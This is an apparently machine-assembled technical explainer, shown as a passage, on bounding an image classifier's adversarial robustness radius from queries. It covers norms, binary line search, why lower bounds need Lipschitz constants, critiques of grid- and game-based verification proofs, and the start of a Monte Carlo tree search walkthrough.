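# Estimating Adversarial Robustness Radius from Queries Alone

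## The robustness radius and what a query reveals

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. An image classifier, for instance, takes a photograph's pixel values and returns "stop sign" or "cat". Small, well-chosen changes to an input can alter its label even when a person would hardly notice them, and researchers call an input changed this way an adversarial example. A classifier's robustness radius at a given input is the distance from that input to the nearest one that gets a different label. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, call it the maximum safe radius. They show a road-sign image for which a change of Euclidean length 0.88 switches the label from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight", so the radius at that image is at most 0.88.

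An analyst who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which give the direction in which the model's scores change fastest, and follow them towards a new label. Outsiders usually don't have the weights and can only send inputs and read the outputs, with each input counting as one query. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this is the realistic setting, because deployed systems rarely expose confidence scores, let alone gradients. Some models have no gradients to expose. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, give the example of gradient-boosted decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. A closed model can still be attacked, because a black-box attacker needs only the access that every customer has, according to SC Magazine's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*,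 an article on guidance from the US standards institute.

Queries can establish an upper bound on a system's robustness radius. It is much harder to determine whether they can also establish a lower bound, which auditors need to know before they can call the system safe.

### Definition and norms

Write f(x) for the label of input x. The robustness radius at x is

r(x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) },

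where x′ ranges over every legal input. For images, "legal" means that each pixel value stays within its range, usually 0 to 1 after rescaling. The bars stand for a norm, the rule that measures the size of a change. If δ₁, …, δₙ are the changes to the n numbers that make up the input, the norms in most common use here are:

- L0, the count of entries that changed at all
- L2, the Euclidean length √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)
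- L-infinity, the largest single change, max |δᵢ|

An L-infinity distance of 8/255 on a colour image lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An L0 distance depends on whether it counts pixels or dimensions, which Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) distinguish in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. A colour pixel has three dimensions, so changing all three values of one pixel can count as 1 or as 3.

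The definition above is untargeted, meaning that any other label counts. A targeted search looks for the nearest input that the model gives one particular label. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), the proposal for a public competition, illustrates the untargeted case with a stop sign that a model fails to recognise and the targeted case with a $10 cheque that a model reads as $1,000,000. The untargeted radius is the smallest of the targeted radii, so a successful targeted search also gives an upper bound on the untargeted radius, though often a loose one.

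### A worked example

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, a and b, and the model computes the score 3a + 4b − 10. It returns "positive" when the score is above zero and "negative" when it is below. The decision boundary, where the label changes, is the line 3a + 4b = 10. At the point (4, 2) the score is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10.

The radius has an exact formula when the score is linear. The L2 radius is the score divided by the L2 norm of the coefficients, and the L-infinity radius is the score divided by the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds its attack on neural networks from this exact linear solution.

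| Permitted change | Calculation | Distance to the boundary | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, measured in L2 | 10 / √(3² + 4²) | 2 | (2.8, 0.4) |
| Any, measured in L-infinity | 10 / (3 + 4) | 1.43 | (2.57, 0.57) |
| b only | 10 / 4 | 2.5 | (4, −0.5) |
| a only | 10 / 3 | 3.33 | (0.67, 2) |

These points lie exactly on the boundary, and the label flips just beyond them, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stretch the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. The range of legal inputs also matters. If b could not go below zero, the move along b alone would never change the label, and a tester who tried only that move would find no adversarial example.

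### Searching along a line

A tester who sees only labels can use binary search to measure the distance to the boundary in a chosen direction. For example, in the direction that lowers a and leaves b unchanged, the label is positive at distance 0 and negative at distance 10. A query at the midpoint, 5, returns "negative", so a crossing lies between 0 and 5. The next query, at 2.5, returns "positive", which narrows the interval to between 2.5 and 5. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it from 10 to 10/1024, a little under 0.01, around the true crossing at 3.33. The tester knows that the label is different at the outer end of that interval, so Cheng and colleagues return that end rather than the midpoint.

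A straight line can cross a curved boundary several times, so binary search over a long interval may not find the first crossing. Cheng and colleagues therefore begin with a slow walk outwards in equal steps until the label changes, and bisect only the last step. In the interval above, steps of 0.01 could take up to 1,000 queries, while bisection takes ten. After finding a crossing in one direction, their search starts from that distance in the next, nearby direction and moves 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points. *Sign-OPT* (2019), a later refinement of the method, also states in a footnote that binary search by itself works only in a small local region. The slow walk can still step over a region with a different label if that region is thinner than one step.

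Choosing a line takes many more queries than measuring the distance to the boundary along it. In the linear example, the distance in a given direction is 2/cos θ, where θ is the angle between that direction and the best one. Lowering b alone gives a cosine of 4/5 and a distance of 2.5, while lowering a alone gives a cosine of 3/5 and a distance of 3.33. In two dimensions, a poor guess adds little to the distance. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the best one is typically of the order of 1/√d (and half of all directions lead away from the boundary), so the crossing lies at roughly √d times the radius. For a 32-by-32 colour image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.

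A tester who finds the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions reaches the boundary at roughly √(d/m) times the radius, which is closer than along a single random direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves bounds of this kind for linear boundaries and for curved ones with small enough curvature. Brendel and colleagues report that, in practice, a line search along a random direction gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of ordinary attacks.

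Cheng and colleagues treat the problem as a search over directions. They define g(θ) as the distance to the nearest adversarial example in direction θ, and look for the θ that minimizes g. Each evaluation of g requires a binary search. The global minimum of g is the L2 radius, but the search over θ may stop at a local minimum instead.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and failed searches

An upper bound on the radius is a distance at which someone has found an adversarial example, and a lower bound is a distance within which none exists. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who call the radius the minimum adversarial distortion, note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that any successful attack gives an upper bound, while a lower bound is hard to obtain. A lower bound is harder because it is a claim about every input within that distance, whereas an upper bound rests on one input,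 which anyone can check by sending it to the model again.

A search can fail at a distance greater than the radius, so a failed search does not give a lower bound on it. In the linear example, suppose that a tester at (4, 2) makes four queries, moving 2.4 units in each direction along each axis. The lowest of the four scores is 0.4, at (4, −0.4), so every answer is "positive", yet the radius is only 2. The nearest adversarial examples lie just past (2.8, 0.4), in a diagonal direction that the tester did not query.

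More queries help, but checking every possible input to close the gap is infeasible. If each value in a 32-by-32 colour image can stay the same or move one step up or down on the 0-to-255 scale, there are about 3 to the power 3,072 candidate images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A lower bound therefore requires some knowledge about untested inputs, such as a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Without such knowledge, two models could agree on every query and still differ on inputs in between.

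Searches can also fail for reasons unrelated to distance. Brendel and colleagues describe defences that hide the gradient behind a non-differentiable component, and others that add randomness, which disrupts attempts to estimate the gradient from scores. The adversarial examples are still there, but the attack no longer finds them. They write that such failures led to premature claims of robustness. The problem persists with later attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about AutoAttack, the standard package of attacks behind a widely used public ranking of models. They argue that a good result may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the ranking does not show which.

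### Levels of access and the query budget

The radius depends on the model, the input and the norm, not on the searcher. The searcher's access to the model affects how much they learn from each query, and so how close to the radius the search is likely to get.

Label-only access, also called hard-label or decision-based access, is the most restricted. In the strict version in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), the searcher sees only the top label, with no probabilities, gradients, parameters or knowledge of the architecture. Score access adds a number for each class. The searcher then usually tries to reduce the margin, which is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), an attack succeeds once the margin is negative. With white-box access, the searcher has the weights and can compute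 gradients directly.

Grey-box access lies in between and has no single definition. SC Magazine gives the example of an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Wu and colleagues use the term for a search guided by a saliency map, which shows which parts of the input most affect the output. They contrast it with a black-box version that picks out image features with a standard vision algorithm and needs nothing from the network. In a transfer attack, the searcher works indirectly by training a substitute model, attacking it, and trying the result on the real one. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark with 29 query-based methods, treats transfer attacks as a separate category. These attacks can produce a valid upper bound, but Cheng and colleagues note that they usually need much larger changes to the input.

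A score query reveals more than a label query. Label queries at (4, 2), (5, 2) and (4, 3) all return "positive", while score queries at the same points return 10, 13 and 14. The increases of 3 and 4 from the first point are the coefficients, so a tester who knows that the score is linear can compute the radius exactly. On a neural network, the same differences give only the local slope, which still helps in choosing a search direction. A label-only searcher gets no such help from small steps far from the boundary, because the label does not change. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives this as the reason why many more optimisation methods suit score access.

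The query budget is the number of queries that a search may spend on one input. In the 2018 competition, Brendel and colleagues allowed attacks 1,000 label queries per image. At ten queries per binary search, that is enough to search about 100 directions, on images with 12,288 dimensions. Cheng and colleagues needed up to 30,000 queries to find barely visible changes for their decision trees. Papers do not always count queries the same way. Scionis and colleagues, whose attacks use gradients, count each forward and each backward pass through the model as a query. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) observe that most methods count all queries equally. Some queries may be riskier to send than others, for instance if a service suspends accounts that send too many forbidden images. When Salmani and colleagues adapted existing label-only attacks to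 account for such differences, they obtained improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

### From single inputs to a whole model

A radius describes one input, so to describe a model, researchers estimate radii over a test set and summarise them. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses the mean. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also use the mean, but first divide each radius by the norm of the input. Brendel and colleagues scored each model in their competition by the median, across images, of the smallest L2 distance that any of the top five attacks found.

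If five inputs have radii 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 and 9, the mean is 3 and the median is 2. If the search finds no adversarial example for the last input, the median is still 2, but the mean is undefined until someone assigns that input a value. The competition organisers used a conservative upper bound. But the median becomes infinite when the search fails on more than half of the inputs, as *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes in a footnote.

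Robust accuracy keeps more of the information. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change within a given distance. In practice, researchers measure the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under the attacks they try. In the five-input example, if all the original labels are right, robust accuracy at distance 1.5 is 60%. Plotting it against distance gives a curve that starts at ordinary accuracy and falls. The median radius is where the curve passes 50%, and the area under the curve is the mean radius, with misclassified inputs counting as zero. Many attacks are fixed-size, meaning they only look for an adversarial example within a preset distance. For these, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search to find the smallest distance at which the attack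 works.

Comparing models at a single point on the curve can mislead, because their ranking can change with distance. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. At an L-infinity distance of 1/255, a model trained on adversarial examples kept 62% robust accuracy, against 57% for a model trained with a loss function designed for robustness. At 8/255 the order reversed, with 8% for the first model and 27% for the second. Of the 22 conference papers on robustness that they checked, 12 gave results for only one distance. Rankings of recent defences are also unstable. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the customary distance, all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking.

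Each of these summaries is a bound in the same direction as the radius bounds used to compute it. If a search returns 2.5 for an input whose radius is 2, the estimate of robust accuracy is too high at any distance between 2 and 2.5. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Methods that prove lower bounds on the radius give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is often far too low, according to *RobustBench* (2020). The winning entry in the 2018 competition, described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance, but the distances compared were upper bounds from five particular attacks.

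*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, includes a check that needs only the model's outputs. As the permitted distance grows, the attack should succeed more often, and at very large distances accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. If accuracy levels off well above that level, this suggests that the attack's search is failing. Even if the curve passes this check, it may still lie well above the model's true accuracy under attack.

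## Theory: when a finite search can bound the radius

Wu and colleagues (2020) use a Lipschitz constant to bound the radius from below. They search only the points of a grid around the input and rely on the constant to rule out a change of label between those points. They conclude that the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid exceeds the true radius by at most a known error.

For images, no grid that contains an adversarial example can meet the condition behind this conclusion in the L2 norm. A weaker result holds if a valid constant is known, because a finite search can then prove lower bounds arbitrarily close to the radius. But for images this search needs far more queries than is feasible, and the constant cannot be determined from queries alone.

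### The grid and its error bound

Start at the input x and let every entry change by a whole number of steps of size t. The inputs that one can reach in this way form a grid of n-dimensional cubes with side t, where n is the number of entries. In the Lk norm, opposite corners of a cube are this far apart:

d(k, t) = (n · tᵏ)^(1/k)

The diagonal d(k, t) of a grid cube with side t in n dimensions is √n · t in L2, n · t in L1 (the norm that adds up the absolute changes), and t in L-infinity. The centre of the cube is the point farthest from the grid points, at half the diagonal from every corner, so every input between grid points lies within ½d(k, t) of one of them.

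A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 entries, so √n is 28 and half the covering distance in L2 is 14t. Limiting the error to 0.1 then requires a step of about 0.007. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that means about 141 levels per pixel. The table compares the norms for the same range of pixel values.

| Norm | Error, ½d(k, t) | Step for an error of 0.1 | Levels per pixel | Grid points over the full pixel range |
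|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 392t | 0.00026 | 3,921 | about 10²⁸¹⁷ |
| L2 | 14t | 0.0071 | 141 | about 10¹⁶⁸⁵ |
| L-infinity | 0.5t | 0.2 | 6 | about 10⁶¹⁰ |

(An error of 0.1 is much coarser in L-infinity, where it lets every pixel move by a tenth of its range, than in L1, where it is the total for all pixels.)

Even if the grid covers the space, the label could change close to a grid point without changing at the point itself. Lipschitz constants limit how close such a change can be. For each class c, let K_c be a number such that the score of c changes by at most K_c times the distance moved. At a grid point u with label A, let the margin g(u) be A's score minus the runner-up's, and let K be the largest value of K_A + K_c over the classes c other than A. The margin shrinks by at most K per unit of distance, so the label cannot change within a distance g(u)/K of u.

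Wu and colleagues require that this safe distance reach at least half the covering distance at every grid point u in the search region:

d(k, t) ≤ 2g(u)/K

Write r for the true radius and R for the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. The proof that R exceeds r by at most ½d(k, t) has four steps:

1. Grid points are ordinary inputs, so the nearest adversarial grid point cannot be closer than the nearest adversarial example overall. Hence r ≤ R.
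2. Take the nearest adversarial example overall, at distance r. Some grid point u lies within ½d(k, t) of it.
3. If u had the original label, the margin condition would extend that label to everything within ½d(k, t) of u, including the adversarial example. This is a contradiction, so u is itself adversarial.
4. By the triangle inequality, u is at most r + ½d(k, t) away from x. Hence R ≤ r + ½d(k, t).

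Together these give R − ½d(k, t) ≤ r ≤ R.

Step 2 has a small gap at the edge of the search region. Wu and colleagues use only grid points within a distance d of the original input, so an input just inside that limit may have its nearest grid point just outside it. In one dimension, with a step of 1 and a limit of 1.9, the usable grid points are −1, 0 and 1, and the input at 1.9 is 0.9 away from the nearest one instead of at most 0.5. Extending the search by ½d(k, t) beyond the limit closes the gap.

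The argument also needs access to the model's scores, since a tester who sees only labels cannot compute the margin. It excludes models whose scores jump, such as the gradient-boosted trees that Cheng and colleagues attacked, because such models have no Lipschitz constant. Wu and colleagues point out that all the image networks they studied have one.

### Next to the decision boundary

The condition must hold at every grid point, including those right beside the decision boundary, where the margin falls to zero. Suppose the search region contains an adversarial grid point. A path along the grid from x to that point changes one pixel by one step at a time. The label first changes between a grid point u that still has the original label and a neighbour v, at distance t from u, that doesn't.

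If the condition holds at u, the label is constant within ½d(2, t) = ½√n · t of u. With more than four entries, ½√n is greater than 1, so v, which is one step from u, lies within this distance and must have the original label, a contradiction. For the 784-pixel image, the distance is 14 steps. The same contradiction arises in L1 with more than two entries. In these norms, the condition can therefore hold throughout the region only if no grid point there is adversarial, so the error bound on R never applies when the search has found an R.

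There is no immediate contradiction under the L-infinity norm, because the zone reaches only half a step. But the margin would have to drop from at least Kt/2 to zero when a single pixel changes by t. That pixel alone would have to cause at least half of the largest change possible when all the pixels move by t, which is implausible for a network that uses the whole image.

A finer grid doesn't help, because the smallest positive score on the grid shrinks along with the required score, as the linear example from the previous section shows. The score 3a + 4b − 10 changes by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance, so K = 5. With a step of 0.1, half the covering distance is 0.071, and the condition requires a score of at least 0.35 at every positive grid point. The grid point (2.7, 0.5) has a score of only 0.1. With a step of 0.01, the requirement falls to 0.035, but the grid point (2.79, 0.41) has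 a score of 0.01.

The error bound can hold even when its condition fails. In the example with a step of 0.1, the nearest negative grid point is (2.9, 0.3), at a distance of 2.025. The true radius is 2, so the error is 0.025, which is within the bound of 0.071. The proof does not guarantee this, because without the margin condition a thin adversarial region near a boundary could lie between the grid points.

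### The earlier version of the argument

Wicker and colleagues had published a first version of the argument at a conference. It differs by covering the space with L1 balls of radius t/2 centred on the grid points, and an appendix justifies the covering by referring to the definitions. The covering works in one dimension, where the balls are intervals that meet halfway between grid points. It fails in two dimensions, because the centre of a grid square is at an L1 distance of t from each corner, twice the radius of the balls. The balls are diamonds there, and they cover half of the area. In n dimensions they cover 1/n! of the volume, which for ten entries is less than one part in three million.

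Wicker and colleagues note that another norm would work as long as its balls cover the region. L-infinity balls of radius t/2 are cubes that fill the space exactly, so the theorem holds for them. However, the rule for choosing the step uses a Lipschitz constant for L1. A point t/2 away in L-infinity can be nt/2 away in L1, so the step must be n times smaller than the rule allows. The later version corrects this by using d(k, t), which grows with n in L1 and L2.

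The other difference is in the margin. Wicker and colleagues use a single margin for the whole network, the smallest change in a class's confidence between any two inputs with different labels, and let the step be at most twice this margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together, and a network with a Lipschitz constant then gives them nearly equal confidences. The margin is therefore zero, and so is the permitted step. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the margin from the training and test images. The estimate would be positive, because a finite set of images rarely includes two with different labels that are very close together, but it would be too large to support a guarantee.

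Wu and colleagues replaced the single number with the margin at each grid point. This is an improvement because a tester can get the margin from a query, and the margin is well above zero far from the boundary.

### A lower bound that holds

Wicker and colleagues concluded only that a ball contains no adversarial example if the condition holds throughout the ball and none of its grid points is adversarial. This claim is weaker than the later paper's because it doesn't bound the error of an estimated radius. The argument for the weaker claim is sound if the covering is correct.

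For any distance ρ smaller than the true radius, every input within ρ has the original label, so the margin in that ball has a smallest value above zero, unless another class ties with the original somewhere in the ball. A sufficiently small step then meets the condition at every grid point in the ball, which proves that the radius is at least ρ. In the linear example, a step of 0.07 is enough to prove a lower bound of 1.9. As ρ approaches the true radius of 2, the step must shrink towards zero. Any adversarial example found farther out gives an upper bound, so the two bounds can approach the radius from both sides.

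A single query at x gives a lower bound on the radius, which is the margin at x divided by K. In the linear example this bound is 10/5 = 2, which is exact because a linear score has the same slope everywhere. A neural network's slope varies, and K must be at least as large as the steepest slope, so for most inputs the one-query bound is well below the radius. Further queries can raise the bound, because each one adds a safe ball around the queried point.

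### The cost of the search

According to Wu and colleagues, the computing time is polynomial in d/t, the number of steps that fit into the search distance, and exponential in n. The degree of the polynomial is n, so halving the step on a 784-pixel image multiplies the number of grid points by about 2⁷⁸⁴, or 10²³⁶. Wu and colleagues estimate that a search tree built move by move instead would have roughly 1,000²⁰ nodes for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

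For an image of ordinary size, nearly all of the lower bound that a Lipschitz constant can practically support comes from the first query, however the other queries are arranged. Suppose that a tester wants to raise the one-query bound by 10%, and that no other queried point has a larger margin than the input itself. The safe balls around those points are then no larger than the first, and together they must cover a ball that is 10% wider. By volume alone, this takes at least 1.1⁷⁸⁴ balls in 784 dimensions, or about 10³², as long as the wider ball stays within the legal pixel range. Points with larger margins would reduce the count, but they would have to be common throughout the ball to reduce it enough to matter.

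Systems that accept only 256 levels per pixel have a finite number of legal inputs. A grid with a step of 1/255 that starts from a legal image contains all of them, so an exhaustive search would give the exact radius without a Lipschitz constant. The obstacle is the number of inputs to check. A Lipschitz constant lets the search skip some of them, but in high dimensions far too many remain.

### The search as a game

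Wu and colleagues turn the search into a game between two players who take turns, instead of enumerating the grid. They first divide the pixels into features, which are separate groups such as the regions of a picture. The first player picks a feature. The second player picks one entry in that feature, such as one colour value of one pixel, and raises or lowers it by t. Play ends when the image gets the target label or moves farther than d from the original. The payoff is the distance between the final image and the original.

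In the cooperative version, both players try to minimize this distance. Their moves can reach every grid point in the region, and only grid points, so the best result they can achieve is R, the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. Wu and colleagues also prove that each player has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and depends only on the current image.

The reduction allows the use of algorithms developed for games, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which can explore a promising part of the tree and stop at any time with the best adversarial example found so far. The distance to that example is a valid upper bound on R. Dividing the image into features also gives these algorithms fewer options to compare at each first move. However, the reduction adds no information about the model, and the value of the game is as hard to compute as R. A lower bound from the game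 still requires the Lipschitz constant, as well as a systematic search of the tree down to some depth.

How the image is divided into features affects how quickly a partial search finds a good adversarial example, but it doesn't change the value of the cooperative game, since the players may use all features in turn.

### Feature robustness

If the first player tries to make the distance large while the second tries to make it small, the game measures a different quantity, which Wu and colleagues call feature robustness. This is how much change the image can withstand when an opponent of the attacker chooses which part of the image the attacker may alter.

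Their example is a picture with four features: sky, trees, a cat and grass. For simplicity they count changed pixels, and they let the first player choose one feature for the whole game. An attacker who may change any pixels needs two. An attacker who may change only one feature needs:

- three pixels in the sky
- four in the trees
- three in the cat
- five in the grass

The radius is 2, and the feature robustness is 5, which is the value for the grass. With a budget of seven pixels, the attacker succeeds whichever feature the first player chooses. With a budget of four, the first player can prevent an adversarial example by restricting the attacker to the grass. Wu and colleagues call adversarial examples "controllable" in this case. With a budget of one pixel, no adversarial example exists.

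Feature robustness is never smaller than the radius, because restricting the attacker cannot make an attack easier. It shows which parts of an image the model is most sensitive to, but it overstates safety unless something confines the attacker to one part of the image. An auditor who reported 5 for this picture would miss the two-pixel attack.

Pixel counts are convenient for the example, but Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't extend to L0. However small the grid step is, an input between grid points may differ from the nearest grid point in every pixel, which is the largest possible L0 distance. The general definition of feature robustness adds up the lengths of successive moves, whereas the game uses the direct distance from the original image. Two steps of length t in different pixels have a total length of 2t but end only √2 · t away in L2. The two measures agree in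 L1 if no move reverses an earlier one, but not in general, so the claimed equality between the game's value and the definition requires changing one of them.

### Lipschitz constants from weights

All of these lower bounds depend on K. Overestimating K weakens them but leaves them valid, whereas underestimating it can make them false. A guarantee therefore needs an upper bound on the true constant.

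Wu and colleagues assume that the tester has such a bound, and describe their method as mainly black-box on that basis. They say that a loose constant is easy to compute, but acknowledge that the tools they name for this, such as FastLin and CROWN, need the network's architecture and parameters. Someone with access to the weights must therefore supply the constant before the black-box search begins.

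The easiest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. This works because, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, when one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the L2 constant is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1. Many classifiers end with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Luo and colleagues show that its constant is ½, where some earlier work had used 1. That error did not invalidate guarantees, because an overestimate of the constant is still an upper bound.

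A small network shows how loose the product can be. The first layer turns a number z into the pair (z, −z), ReLU is applied to both, and the second layer adds the results. The output is the absolute value of z, whose true constant is 1. Each of the two matrices stretches vectors by up to √2, so the product rule gives 2. If ten copies of this network run in sequence, the output is still the absolute value of z, but the rule gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The rule gives the stretch that would occur if every layer received the input it stretches most, which never happens here. For large language models, *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the product as a significantly loose upper bound.

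Exact computation avoids the slack but soon becomes too slow. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact methods, including integer programming and branch-and-bound search, all of which take exponential time.

Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, offers a compromise. LipSDP, the best-known method of this kind, replaces each activation function with limits on its slope, such as 0 and 1 for ReLU. It then finds the smallest Lipschitz constant it can prove for every network that has the same weights and whose activation slopes stay within those limits. The actual network is one of these, so the bound holds for it. The bound is usually tighter than the product because LipSDP analyses the layers together.

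The LipSDP problem grows with the depth of the network, and researchers have recently tried to make it manageable. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes ECLipsE, which works through the layers one at a time and keeps only a constant number of matrices in memory. In experiments, its bounds were nearly as tight as those of LipSDP. A variant in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives each neuron its own slope limits. Within a small region around one input, many ReLU neurons stay on or stay off, so their slope is fixed and the bound can be tighter. Such a local Lipschitz constant is enough for a lower bound on the radius if it holds throughout the ball in question.

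The guarantees these methods give depend on their proofs being correct, and one of the proofs was wrong. The original LipSDP paper allowed a matrix in the calculation to be full, but others later found counterexamples. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids these counterexamples by requiring the matrix to be diagonal.

### Lipschitz constants from samples

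A tester without the weights can query pairs of inputs and compute the slope between them, which is the difference in score divided by the distance. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) counts such finite-difference schemes among the most general methods, since they don't depend on the model's internals. The largest slope in the sample is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and guaranteeing a radius requires an upper bound.

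In the linear example, the scores of 10, 13 and 14 at (4, 2), (5, 2) and (4, 3) give pairwise slopes of 3, 4 and 0.71, so the estimated constant is 4, while the true one is 5. Dividing the score at (4, 2) by the estimate gives 10/4 = 2.5, so the tester would declare the input safe up to that distance, although the radius is only 2.

Larger samples reduce the error but don't remove it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) compares a certified upper bound with the largest slopes found by 10 million random samples and by an active search for steep places. Random sampling generally underestimates the Lipschitz constant, by an amount that depends on the number and variety of samples, so the paper uses both sampling methods only to check how loose the certified bound might be. *Fitting Is Not Enough* uses the sampled value as a practical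 measure of smoothness and notes that it doesn't strictly satisfy the definition of a Lipschitz constant. The sampled value is reasonable for comparing models but isn't sufficient to certify one.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, is a way to extrapolate beyond the sample. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The tester draws a batch of pairs, records the steepest slope, and repeats this for many batches. The tester then fits the maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper endpoint. That endpoint is the estimated constant, and it can be higher than any slope in the sample.

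The estimate depends on the assumption that the observed maxima follow the fitted curve up to the true maximum. According to *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), such an estimate converges to the true constant only as the amount of data goes to infinity. With limited data, the result is a value with a confidence level. If a very steep region is so small that no batch has sampled it, the observed maxima won't reflect it, and the fitted curve will end below the true maximum.

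No statistical refinement can remove this problem without a further assumption. For any finite set of queries, one class's score could have a narrow spike at an unqueried point that falls back to zero before it reaches any queried input. The spike leaves every answer unchanged, but it can be arbitrarily steep, and if it is tall enough it also changes the label. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, makes the general point for noisy simulations that one cannot estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless every input has been sampled, because the constant is a maximum over the whole space. Despite its title, the paper constructs a lower confidence bound, which approaches the true constant as samples accumulate. Keslin suggests that, at a low enough confidence level, this bound will often overestimate the constant and so serve as an upper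 bound "in some sense", but an auditor could not treat that as proof.

Of the two routes, only the one through the weights gives a guarantee, and a tester limited to queries cannot use it. Sampling can still refute a claimed constant, because a single pair of inputs with a steeper slope disproves it. This could be useful if a developer disclosed a constant with the system. Luo and colleagues describe networks built from matrices that never stretch a vector, so the constant is at most 1 by design. An auditor with score access to such a network could obtain a lower bound on the radius from one query. The bound would depend on the developer's claim, which no number of queries could confirm.

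## Tree search over perturbations, step by step

The grid around an image has too many points to check, so Wicker and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, explore only part of the game tree. Both groups use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to look for close adversarial examples, which give upper bounds on the radius. For lower bounds, Wu and colleagues use A* and alpha-beta pruning, older algorithms that search the tree systematically.

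The upper bounds are valid whenever the search stops, as long as the tester checks the label of the image the search returns. But MCTS converges to the nearest adversarial example on the grid only in a sense with no practical use, and the argument for the A* lower bound fails in L2, the norm in which Wu and colleagues demonstrate the bound.

### Choosing which pixels to change

A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, and each can go up or down, so there are 1,568 possible first moves. Wicker and colleagues narrow the choice with SIFT (Scale-Invariant Feature Transform), a standard algorithm for finding distinctive points in an image. SIFT blurs the image at several levels and marks points that are lighter or darker than their surroundings at successive levels. Each marked point, or keypoint, has a position, a size and a response strength, which reflects how persistently the point appears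 across the blur levels. SIFT uses only the image, so this step requires no queries.

The keypoints then become a probability distribution over pixels, known as a Gaussian mixture. Each keypoint gets a bell curve centred on its position, with a width set by its size. In random play, the first player picks a keypoint with a probability proportional to its response strength, and the second player draws a pixel from that keypoint's curve. With two keypoints of strength 3 and 1, the first player picks the stronger one 75% of the time. The curves never fall to zero, so any pixel can come up. (The printed formula multiplies the curves, whereas a mixture adds them. A product of bell curves is a single bell curve, so Wicker and colleagues presumably meant the sum.)

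This approach assumes that the model depends on roughly the same parts of the picture as human vision does. Wicker and colleagues warn that SIFT and a neural network may not detect identical features, and they rely on the tree search to correct the initial probabilities as query results come in. They say the search can also start from random probabilities, but will then converge more slowly.

In their grey-box version, Wu and colleagues use a saliency map instead of SIFT. They rank the pixels by their effect on the model's output and divide the ranking into separate groups, ten in some examples. Unlike SIFT, the map reflects the particular model under test, but it must be computed from that model. A tester with score access could do this by raising and lowering each pixel once, which takes 1,568 queries on the greyscale image before the search begins. Such a map would miss pixels that matter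 only in combination.

In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues let each move set one pixel to its highest or lowest value instead of shifting it by a small step t. This suits the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes. But the search no longer covers the grid that the theoretical guarantee relies on, and it cannot find an adversarial example that requires changing a pixel to an intermediate value.

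### One round of the search

MCTS keeps a partial tree in memory, with the original image at the root. Each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the algorithm moves from parent to child until it reaches a leaf. It favours children whose playouts have ended close to the original image and children with few visits.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the leaf's children to the tree. These are the features if the first player is to move, or the possible pixel changes within the chosen feature if the second player is.
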